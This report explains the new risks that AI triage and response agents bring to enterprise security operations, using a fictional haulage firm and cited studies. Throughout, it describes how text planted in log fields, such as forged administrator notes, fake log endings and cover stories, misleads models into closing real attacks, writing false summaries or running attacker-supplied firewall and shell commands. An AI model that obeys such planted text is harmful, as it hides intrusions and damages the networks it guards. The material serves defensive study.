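# New security risks that AI tools bring into enterprise cybersecurity

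## What do security teams use AI for, and which of its risks are new?

Enterprise cybersecurity is the work of protecting a company's computers, accounts and data from intruders. Security teams increasingly rely on AI security tools, which use a language model or a trained classifier to read logs, assess suspicious files, filter email or respond to attacks. Trained classifiers have filtered spam since the early 2000s, and language models came into use after 2022. The tools help with a volume of work that no staff could handle by hand. They also give attackers another target, because an attacker partly controls the content of the logs, files and emails that the tools check for evidence of an attack.

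### From log entry to response

Most large companies have a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches the company's systems for attacks and responds to them. The team works from telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and other records that systems produce about their activity. A web server records each page request, a laptop records each program that starts, and a sign-in service records each password attempt. The company's SIEM (security information and event management system) collects these records in one searchable place, runs detection rules over them, and raises an alert when a rule matches. For example, a rule might look for twenty failed logins from one address within a minute.

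Security teams usually divide the work of handling alerts into three tiers, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Tier 1 analysts do the triage, making the first judgement of whether an alert is dangerous and how urgent it is, and then close it or escalate it to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts investigate the incident, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders that no rule caught. If the attack is real, the team responds by blocking an address, cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an account, often through software that runs these steps from a prepared script.

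Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operations center, where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. At that rate, a screening tool that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless alerts still passes on about 100 false alarms for every true one. Overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts or skim for the ones marked severe, and a careful intruder can go unnoticed among the alerts they skip.

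Better rules would not remove the problem, because in many cases the rule has worked correctly and the activity merely looks suspicious, as when an administrator runs a tool that intruders also use. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call these alerts benign triggers and point out that an analyst can dismiss them only after checking the local context. They also stress that an escalated alert gets a second look, while a closed one may never be reviewed again.

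For example, a fictional haulage company, Marlbeck Freight, runs a public web server where customers track their parcels. A firewall in front of the server logs each request's time, the sender's network address, the page requested and the text sent to identify the browser. The SIEM collects this log and raises alerts from it. An AI triage agent searches the SIEM for activity related to each alert, then closes the alert or escalates it with a written summary. In urgent cases, the agent can also call a response tool that blocks addresses, isolates machines and disables accounts. A trained classifier on every Marlbeck laptop also scores new files and sends alerts to the same SIEM.

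Two fields in the firewall record, the page requested and the browser description, contain text that the visitor's software supplied. Anyone on the internet can therefore get Marlbeck's triage agent to read a sentence they wrote, without needing an account, a password or a software flaw.

### How many teams use these tools

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell AI security tools. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) is a better starting point because SANS sells training instead, although the survey had sponsors. Of its 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% informally. Crowley (2026), who wrote the survey report, sees a new operational risk in informal use, because the tools can produce confident, well-formatted output that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge.

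Other surveys put the share of organizations or security teams using AI for security anywhere from 25% to 77%, mostly because they count different things. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organizations have adopted AI for cybersecurity. Common uses include detecting phishing (52%), responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and analyzing user behavior (40%). In the same survey, 43% use AI to automate security operations, according to TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks*. At the low end, the security vendor Flashpoint found that only 25% of security teams had "actively deployed" AI, as reported in Palmer (2026), *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Active deployment is a stricter test than having used a chatbot on a log file, and is probably closer to what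 the 36% in the SANS survey have done.

In the SOC-CMM survey of roughly 200 security operations centers (SOCs), the use of AI agents rose 118% in a year and the use of AI assistants for analysts rose 145% (The Hacker News, 2026). Without starting levels, it is hard to tell from these rates how common agents now are. About 10% of respondents reported excellent value from AI. The article reporting these results came from Conifers, which sells a competing product and has a reason to emphasize disappointment with existing ones.

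In both SOC surveys, many teams use the AI tools they buy without customizing them. Crowley's survey puts the share at 38%, with another 31% customizing products and 20% building their own, while the SOC-CMM data puts it at about 65%. This matters for security because an attacker who can obtain the same product can practice against it before targeting a customer.

### A classifier, a language model and an agent

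In these surveys, "AI" covers kinds of software that work and fail in quite different ways. The classifier on Marlbeck's laptops labels each file malicious or harmless. It reduces the file to a list of numbers called features, such as its size, how random its bytes look and which operating-system functions it calls. The trained model computes a score from these numbers, and the file is labelled malicious if the score reaches a threshold. Ndichu and colleagues write the equivalent for filtering alerts as a function *f*: ℝ<sup>*d*</sup> → {pass, suppress}, where *d* is the number of features. Such a model cannot follow an instruction in the file, because the file's words affect the result only by changing these numbers. To fool it, an attacker has to change the malware so that it scores below the threshold but still works, which is known as evasion.

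Language models take in and produce text, which suits security tasks that need more than a score. Classifiers give labels or rankings, as *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) points out, but incident responders need an account of what happened. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh and Fevzi (2025) list log analysis, triage, detection and quick access to threat knowledge among the uses. When a language model only writes summaries, a wrong summary does harm by misleading the analyst who believes it.

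An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as searches or commands, and choose its next step based on the results. Marlbeck's triage agent might read an alert about failed page requests, search for other traffic from the same address, find a successful login made an hour after the failed requests, and look up that account. Older automation follows a fixed procedure and cannot add a step when the results call for more evidence.

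AI agents are still uneven at investigating security alerts, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company telemetry through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time, with the correct answers hidden. The agents had to gather their own evidence through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Five widely used agent designs, from a single quick pass to elaborate self-checking, each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. One cause was how they handled empty search results. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks, apparently treating the lack of records as evidence that nothing had happened.

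The researchers then built their own design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attacks and, by their figures, wrongly escalated only about 1% of the harmless alerts, which is a good result on this test. But attacks made up 18% of the test alerts, compared with 0.01% measured in a live SOC, where the same 1% error rate would produce the hundred false alarms per real attack calculated above. The test attacks also varied little, as two web-server rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts.

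People in the field are cautious about letting AI agents act on their own judgments. In Help Net Security's *Bringing AI into the SOC means watching for shadow AI* (2026), Vince Stoffer of the network-monitoring vendor Corelight reports that users of agents triage faster and see fewer false positives, but he says a person still needs to be involved before an agent blocks anything or takes other response actions.

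### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models, and the agents built on them, share a weakness that comes from how they process text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. For a sequence of tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, *P*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

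Everything the model can take into account must fit in that sequence, whose maximum length is called the context window. A single incident can produce millions of log entries, far more than fits, so another component has to choose which records the model gets. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the tool. Marlbeck's might tell the agent to assess each alert, search for related activity and escalate anything it cannot explain. The alert comes after these instructions.

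Tool calls add more text to the same sequence. To call a tool, the model writes text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs, such as a SIEM search for one address over the past day. Ordinary software around the model recognizes the format, runs the search and appends the results to the sequence, and the model continues from there. By the time Marlbeck's agent reaches a verdict, its context holds the company's instructions, the alert, several batches of log records and the model's own earlier output in a single sequence of tokens.

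IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* illustrates prompt injection with a translation app. The developer instructs the model to translate the following text into French, and the app adds whatever the user types. If the user tells the model to ignore that instruction and output another phrase, the model receives two instructions in one piece of text and may follow the later one. Developers mark off the parts of a prompt and train models to give the system prompt priority, but the markers are themselves part of the input, and the learned priority can fail. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction internally.

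In the translation app, the attacker is the user, but attacks on security tools more often use indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in material that a model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction. This requires no access to the AI system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. A recruiter could insist on plain application forms, but a SOC has less choice about the material it handles because its job is to examine what intruders leave behind.

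### A test of novelty

Agents can act faster than people can check them, and an early error can spread as later steps build on it. This report covers the other risks that AI security tools bring, including instructions hidden in evidence and confidential data leaking through the tool.

Vendors and researchers readily call such risks new, and security teams have reason to be skeptical, having spent decades on forged records, disguised malware and programs with too many permissions. Three questions help to sort the cases:

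1. Does the attack need the AI tool to exist?
2. Does an established fix carry over?
3. Does the attack corrupt the defender's judgement as well as the defended system?

Suppose an intruder steals an analyst's password and logs in to Marlbeck's SIEM. The theft works just as well at a company with no AI, and a second login factor is a well-understood remedy. The intruder may then mislead the analysts by deleting records, but intruders were wiping logs long before anyone connected language models to them, so a yes to the last question does not make an attack new.

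Suppose the intruder sends Marlbeck's web server a request whose browser description contains an instruction for the triage agent to treat the traffic as an approved test. If no language model read the log, the instruction would be an odd string that a human analyst would probably find suspicious. If David C is right, language models also have no equivalent of the strict separation between commands and input that protects databases, so the established fix is unavailable. If the agent complies, it closes the alert and may record a plausible explanation, so an analyst who checks later starts from the attacker's account of events.

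Many cases will fall in between. If Marlbeck's agent can disable any account in the company, an outsider who deceives it gains a power that came with the AI tool. Yet part of the remedy is the old rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the permissions its task needs. The question about fixes matters most in practice for a security team, because when a new attack has an old remedy, the team can mostly apply what it already knows. The question about judgement is relevant to how long the damage lasts, because a company may go on trusting its records for months if an attack also misleads the people and tools that would have noticed it.

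## How can text in a log change what an AI analyst concludes?

### One request at Marlbeck

Suppose an intruder looks for a weakness in Marlbeck's parcel-tracking page by sending database commands where a parcel number should be. The intruder also adds a sentence to the browser description saying that the security team has approved this traffic. The sentence has no effect on the web server, but the firewall, which records suspicious requests in full, copies it into the log.

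A decoder in the SIEM then splits the record into named fields, including the sender's address, the page requested and the browser description. A detection rule matches the database commands and raises an alert that contains these fields. When the alert enters the triage model's context, the intruder's sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to classify the alert. If the sentence leads the model to classify the alert as harmless, the agent closes it.

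The detection rule helped the intruder here because its alert carried the sentence to the model. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) divides this route into untrusted telemetry, a semi-trusted SIEM, and a language model that is trusted but vulnerable. It treats the step from the SIEM to the model as the most critical boundary.

An attacker can plant instructions in several log fields, including the browser description. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests in which a consultant at the security company asked language models to summarize short logs. The consultant put an instruction in the browser description to report a different source address without mentioning the change, and the summary gave the false address. The same method worked in the web address and in the username of a failed login to SSH, a common service for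 controlling servers remotely. Anyone who can reach a login page can produce a failed login, so the attacker needs no account.

The consultant's third test, which LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* covers in full, used a failed Windows login. Documentation suggested that usernames were limited to 20 characters, which would leave little room for an instruction. The consultant entered 120 characters as the username and 120 as the domain, and Windows logged all 240. The consultant used those two fields to instruct the model to replace the name and address of the attacking machine with those of a payroll workstation. The model did so and recommended checking the false address for signs of compromise. An analyst who followed that advice would be examining a healthy machine while the attack continued elsewhere.

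The consultant reported the overlong fields in Windows's failed-login records to Microsoft, which decided they did not need an immediate fix. LevelBlue does not name the model that wrote the false summary, so the case is not evidence of a flaw in a Microsoft AI product. All of these were single demonstrations with a very simple system prompt, and they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

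A similar attack did work against a commercial product, Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to Google's cloud customers. For *The Trifecta* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable sent a request to a mock victim's cloud service and put their text in the browser description. The text began with the brackets that normally close a log entry, so the model treated the rest as if it were outside the entry. When the mock victim asked for an explanation of the entry, the summary included the researchers' phishing link. The interface hid the planted text unless the user expanded the details. In response, Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries, which prevents that use of the attack but does not separate the log's text from the model's instructions.

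In a large company, a SIEM may shorten, rename or drop fields before a model sees them, so some fields that an attacker can write will never reach the model. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM. Seymour also tested whether text in each field reached and steered the agents that read from the SIEM. The possible effects include suppressed detections, decoy investigations and "denial of analysis", in which the agent cannot reach any conclusion. The abstract gives no success rates for these effects.

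### Orders, false authority and forged structure

The most detailed measurements come from Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, who compared four kinds of planted text:

- Direct orders tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- Forged authority is a note that appears to come from a SOC administrator, saying that the entry is on an approved list.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log and adds a fake final verdict after it.
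- Disguised orders resemble encoded or system-generated text.

The researchers tested each of the four kinds of planted text on three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarizing it and advising what to do about it. They ran each combination with no defence and with each of three simple defences, which made 48 conditions (4 × 3 × 4). All of them used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each condition had 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless. The researchers added the planted text to one field in each attack entry, chosen at random from the fields an attacker can write to.

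Direct orders changed no labels, even without defences. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that safety training now routinely targets the familiar wording of such orders. Direct orders did corrupt up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations, while disguised orders failed everywhere.

Forged authority was much more effective. With no defence in place, it led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries benign, or about 82 of 120. Direct orders and disguised orders caused no misses on the same task, so the model could evidently recognize these attacks, and the forged note accounts for the errors. Sampling error alone puts the rate between about 60% and 76%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the entries came from templates for six types of attack and are more alike than 120 real incidents would be.

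The 68% is a share of log entries, and an intrusion usually leaves more than one. Suppose an intruder leaves three entries at Marlbeck, each with a forged note, and the model judges them separately. If the three results were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.68³, or about 31%. But the results would probably be related, because a note that works once is likely to work again on a similar entry. The chance of missing the whole intrusion would then be between 31% and 68%.

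The table gives the success rates for the two kinds of text that worked. The first defence put labels around each field and told the model the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the labels and limited the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three verdicts or a few prewritten sentences.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed output |
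|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable output. Without defences, forged structure corrupted 96% of the 120 summaries. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended by calling the activity harmless when the log contradicted that. To write a summary, the model must choose which facts matter and how strongly to state them, so planted text can influence more decisions than when the model only assigns a label.

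It also makes the damage hard to detect automatically. A company might try to catch corrupted summaries by searching for the word "benign" wherever a detection rule has found an attack. Pandey and Bhujang found no explicit benign label in any of the roughly 115 summaries corrupted by forged structure. Those summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. At Marlbeck, such a summary might read, "A visitor requested the parcel-tracking page several times, and the server responded normally." That could be entirely true and still leave out the database commands. Forged authority produced about 59 corrupted summaries, only about eight of which had an explicit benign label, so a search for the word would have missed around 50.

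The exact count may be wrong, because the one corrupted summary that the paper quotes does call the entry benign. The word search is a weak check whatever the count, since a summary can mislead by omission without using any particular word. A more useful check would compare the summary with the alert, for example by confirming that the summary includes the activity that triggered the rule.

False advice was less common but can do more direct harm. With no defence, both forged authority and forged structure led the model to recommend no action or discourage escalation in more than a third of the attacks. Forged authority still succeeded 20% of the time with labelled fields and fixed output.

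Averaged over all three tasks and all four kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with fixed output. That average makes the defence look more effective than it is, because two of the four kinds of text barely worked even without defences. For the other two, forged authority and forged structure, the average with fixed output is 23.5%. An attacker who used the better of these two for each task would corrupt 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

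These figures come from one small model and artificial logs. Pandey and Bhujang also show that such results can go out of date quickly. They built a simulated analyst from the findings of earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of detections. With the real model, direct orders suppressed 0%.

### Hidden evidence and false leads

AI agents are also starting to help investigators collect evidence from affected machines after a break-in. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, describes attacks on one such agent. The agent used MCP to control Velociraptor, a tool that gathers evidence from computers across a network. In this scenario, the intruder already controls one Windows machine and wants to mislead the investigation.

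The intruder creates a scheduled task, which is a command that Windows runs at set times, and hides planted text in its settings. When the agent asks for the machine's scheduled tasks, Velociraptor returns them in JSON, a text format that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each piece of data begins and ends. The planted text starts with closing brackets, as in the attack on Gemini Cloud Assist. The agent misreads where the evidence ends and mistakes the text that follows for a message from an administrator. JSON's strict format doesn't prevent this because an attacker can type the same brackets.

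Nakajima demonstrated three outcomes:

- **Hidden evidence.** The agent reported that it had found no threat. This also worked through the text that an attacker's web server returned when the agent looked up a suspicious connection.
- **False leads.** The agent flagged a genuine update task for Microsoft's Edge browser as malicious and made up reasons for its suspicion.
- **Abused tools.** The agent used Velociraptor's powers on the attacker's behalf, a danger that belongs with the wider problem of deceived tools that can act.

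Nakajima measured only the first outcome, with four models and four versions of the investigator's request. Request A specified the steps of the investigation and an exact JSON format for the answer. Requests B, C and D were progressively more casual, and in D the investigator asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. Nakajima ran each combination of model and request 50 times, for a total of 800 trials.

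| Investigator's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| B: concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 100% | 34% |
| C: brief review | 34% | 72% | 100% | 96% |
| D: casual request | 0% | 88% | 98% | 74% |

With Qwen3-235B, the attack failed in all 50 trials under the strict request and succeeded in all 50 under the concise one. The agent's tools and the planted text were the same in both, so the difference came from the wording of an ordinary request. Zero successes in 50 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6% under the strict request.

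Strict output looks like a much better defence in Nakajima's test than in Pandey and Bhujang's study, where a third of the labels and more than a third of the summaries still went wrong. One reason is that Nakajima's strict request also listed what to look for, namely programs that restart themselves, unusual privileges and odd file locations, while the casual request left the agent to decide what mattered. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the JSON format from the effect of a clearer task. Format is also not the only influence, since Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every attack under the most casual request but failed in 34% of trials under the brief review.

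The attacks also required different outputs from the model. Nakajima planted an instruction to respond with one particular sentence, which had no natural place in the required JSON. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, "benign" was one of the permitted answers, so the forged note only had to make the model choose it. A fixed format restricts what planted text can make a model write, but the text can still influence which permitted answer the model chooses. An attacker who expected JSON could plant a reason to mark the task as not suspicious, but Nakajima did not test such an attack.

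### How much of the log the model sees

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these log tests, which ran three commercial language models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and 88.2% at most. These rates are far above Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% average, but the two studies counted different things. Pandey and Bhujang's average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, while the 83.4% average includes attacks with goals other than changing a verdict.

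Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, so that no single entry looked like an instruction. Filters that examine one entry at a time can miss the split text, but the model later processes the pieces together. This method succeeded 76.4% of the time. Planted text can also stay in storage and take effect only when an analyst asks the model about that part of the log.

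Combining input filters, firmer instructions and output checks reduced the attacks' success rate to 8.4%. The remaining risk depends on the attacker's goal. An outsider trying to plant a false lead needs to succeed only once and can send as many requests as the server will accept. Hiding an intrusion is harder because each failed attempt leaves another suspicious entry for someone to find.

Planted text can lose its effect when the model reads it alongside many other log entries. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, tested log summaries by five small open models over 2,250 runs. The planted text, again in the browser description, was meant to get the attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for reporting the incident. When one such entry appeared among ten log entries, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. Among 50 entries, the text still reached the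 model every time, but the attack never succeeded. Among 100, the search step that chose which records to show the model never selected the planted one, so that result doesn't measure the models' resistance.

A long log is not a dependable defence, though, because investigations tend to narrow the evidence. When Marlbeck's agent searches for all records from one suspicious address, it may receive a dozen, and the intruder may have written part of each. Logs are also short at small companies and on quiet nights.

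### Newer models and plausible stories

Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best available. In November 2026, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested two newer Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Canale simulated a 200-person company with systems based on Google's published descriptions of its own, then injected attacks into the logs. The models read each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. In the prompt, Canale told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and to answer only in JSON, which were two of the defences from the earlier studies.

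Fixed instructions planted in the logs had almost no effect. Even when they appeared in every field the attacker could write to, Flash-Lite closed only one attack because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Gemini 4 sometimes judged the altered cases more severely, presumably because an instruction in a log is itself suspicious. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's finding that direct orders no longer work.

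Canale then let the attacker adapt. A second language model wrote text for the fields an intruder would control, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again. Without any planted text, Flash-Lite had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks and Gemini 4 had dismissed four of 28. Of the remaining attacks, the adaptive attacker got Flash-Lite to dismiss six of 27 on the first attempt (22%) and 15 of 27 within eight attempts (56%). It got Gemini 4 to dismiss four of 24 on the first attempt (17%) and no more within four attempts.

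The texts that succeeded were cover stories that contained no instructions. One program's name suggested a debugging session that engineers had authorized for an urgent repair. One command looked like a routine health check, and one request for emergency access cited a maintenance ticket. Warning the model to treat every field as data does not help against these stories, because they are false data rather than instructions. Pandey and Bhujang's forged authority probably worked similarly, by giving the model a reason to classify the activity as harmless.

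The result for Gemini 4 is imprecise because four successes out of 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 36%. The model can also give different verdicts on the same input, so some of the four may have been borderline cases that it would have closed on a second reading anyway. It resisted much better than Flash-Lite, which suggests that stronger models reduce the problem, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

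An intruder would rarely see the triage model's verdicts outside a test, but the attack can work without them. All four successes against Gemini 4 came on the first attempt, before the attacker had any feedback. An intruder could also practise on another copy of the product. Practising on the target itself would be risky, because more than 80% of the adaptive attacker's attempts led the models to call the case malicious, and a run of failed attempts from one source would give a security team something to investigate.

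An attack can still be visible after the model closes one of its alerts. Canale also tested a complete system in which fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and the model judged only the rest. In that system, the adaptive attacker targeted alerts from seven attacks and got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of them. Both attacks remained visible because each had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. An intrusion that raises only one alert would not have this protection.

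Cover stories can deceive people too, and intruders gave their programs innocent-sounding names long before language models existed. A careful analyst at Marlbeck would look up the maintenance ticket and find that it did not exist, and an AI agent with access to the ticket system could do the same. A model given only the alert can judge the intruder's account only by how plausible it seems.

When a model is misled by false evidence, its written explanation may not reveal the error. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson of Microsoft describes testing a representative triage agent by altering exactly one piece of evidence per trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent, so the mistake looked like competent work. Wilson advises teams to monitor alerts the agent quietly closes before those it noisily escalates.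 Tsegai and colleagues likewise warn that a closed alert may not be reviewed again.

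## What happens when the deceived tool can also act?

Marlbeck's triage agent can close alerts and use the response tool to block addresses, isolate machines or disable accounts. If an intruder's planted text influences one of those response actions, the intruder has changed Marlbeck's network without logging in to it.

### From a sentence to a firewall rule

Once a model has written a tool call, ordinary software carries it out. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an example in an experimental network, where the defending agents used Wazuh, a security system that can also run prepared commands on the machines it monitors. One command blocked traffic by adding a rule to the firewall. Each command took a single input, the machine that should run it, so at every step the agent chose an action and a target.

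Planted text cannot add a new command to a fixed menu like this one, but it can influence both choices. Other agents have a shell, a program that runs any command typed into it, so planted text can supply the whole command.

Suppose an intruder sends Marlbeck's web server a suspicious request. In the request's browser description, the intruder writes that the attack really comes from a different address and that company policy requires the SOC to block that address at once. The address belongs to the gateway connecting Marlbeck's depots to its head office. If the agent accepts the claim and calls the response tool, the depots go offline.

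The intruder has no permission to change Marlbeck's firewall, but the agent does, and it has used that permission for the intruder. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high permissions that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. Nakajima's evidence-gathering agent was also a confused deputy when it used Velociraptor's powers on the attacker's behalf.

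The response tool checks that the call comes from the triage agent and that the agent is allowed to block addresses. Both checks pass, but neither covers which words in the model's context led to the call, and the model keeps no reliable record of that. Marlbeck's logs show the triage agent blocking an address linked to an attack, which is its job. Software that looks for intruders on company machines has the same problem. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, such defences treat an agent's actions as authorized.

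### Blocking the wrong target

Nguyen calls this attack actuator hijacking, after the actuators that turn a control system's decisions into physical movement. In the threat model, the attacker has no access to the SOC and can only generate activity that a monitored machine will log. Nguyen argues that earlier work on prompt injection against SOCs covered only wrong labels, summaries and advice, while the more serious harm comes when the system enforces a decision.

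Nguyen tested eight attack scenarios on a working detection and response system whose language model read the logs and could change the firewall. Without defences, three led to a harmful action. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway. None of the attacks succeeded when Nguyen required every input to a privileged action to come from a trusted field instead of the model's free-text reasoning.

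Three out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and Nguyen used only one model and one installation. The test shows that the whole chain from log to firewall can work on a real system, but it gives little evidence of how often it would. Addington independently describes the same danger, with the example of a SOC agent that isolates a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. Isolating that server could lock out much of a company.

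Automatic blocking had a version of this weakness before language models. Some network protocols let a sender forge the source address, so an attacker can use a fixed rule that blocks every attacking address to block an innocent one. A language model gives the attacker more ways to do this. The attacker can name the target in any text field that reaches the model, and can suggest disabling an account or isolating a machine as easily as blocking an address.

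*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a larger test, set in a simulated company where an intrusion unfolds over up to 15 steps. The agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Some of the evidence contains planted text. Barnes tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 on 40 episodes each.

Obvious orders to ignore instructions succeeded at most 7% of the time, and complex or multilingual texts at most 10%. Text that fitted the investigation succeeded more often, at 15% for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, 20% for Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.2. With 40 episodes per model, those differences could easily be due to chance.

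Barnes counted an attack as successful when the agent's command contained something, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the planted text. This measure would miss an attack like the one on Marlbeck's gateway if the gateway's address also appeared in genuine logs. It could also count a sensible action as a successful attack, for instance if the agent recognized the attack and blocked a domain named in the planted text. Separately, the agents took many wrong actions that no planted text explains.

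### Commands planted in cloud logs

The agents in those tests chose from a short list of actions, but *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could run any command. These were debugging assistants for cloud services, which read logs and error reports to diagnose failures and could then repair them. Security teams use agents of much the same design, and the attacker's route is the same as at Marlbeck. Error messages tend to include the input that caused them, so a user who enters text that causes an error can often get that text into the log.

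Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic cloud records. Some were explicit commands. Others looked like ordinary repair notes, with invented procedure numbers, or split the command across several lines. The commands would have given an account more permissions, sent data out, changed settings, created resources or run the attacker's code. Shah's test software intercepted every command before it could do any damage.

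Each of eight models read each text five times under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per model per prompt. The first prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. The second added that it should only report its findings and not carry out fixes. The third told it to carry out fixes directly.

Shah measures success in two ways. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the model ran any dangerous command, including one it wrote itself. Shah ended each trial at the first dangerous command. The table gives both rates for the prompt that allowed fixes, and the share of trials in which the model detected the attack. The last two columns give the hijack rate under the report-only prompt and the share of dangerous commands on ten harmless records, also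 tested five times each with fixes allowed.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Attack detected | Hijack rate, report only | Dangerous commands, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
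| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

The disguised repair notes show why a model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one. One openly worded attack failed against GPT-4o in all five trials, but another that cited a fake procedure got it to run the planted command in all five. Devstral 2's output justified one such command on the grounds that the log documented the solution. Six of the 32 texts were designed to make the model run the attacker's own code. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran it in 29 of 30 trials, while the two Claude models never did under any prompt.

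Telling the models only to report their findings cut the rate of running the planted command to below 2% in seven of the eight. Llama 3.3 still ran it in 48 of 160 trials, because the tools remained available and the instruction was just more text in its context. Removing the tools, in line with least privilege, would have prevented all 48 regardless of what the model wrote. However, a report-only agent can still recommend the planted command as a repair, and a person may then run it.

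Shah tested the models in April 2026 using texts written by hand and tools that accepted almost any command. The rates are probably higher than they would be for a product with a narrow set of actions.

### Detecting an attack and acting anyway

A model can flag a log entry as suspicious and still issue a harmful command. Both the warning and the command are text the model generates, and the software around it runs any properly formatted tool call, whatever the model wrote beforehand. The warning has no direct effect on what happens next unless the developer adds a rule that stops the agent after a warning.

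In an example from Shah, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed an address to which the command would have sent data. It then ran the rest of the attacker's command, which changed a setting in what appeared to be a live system.

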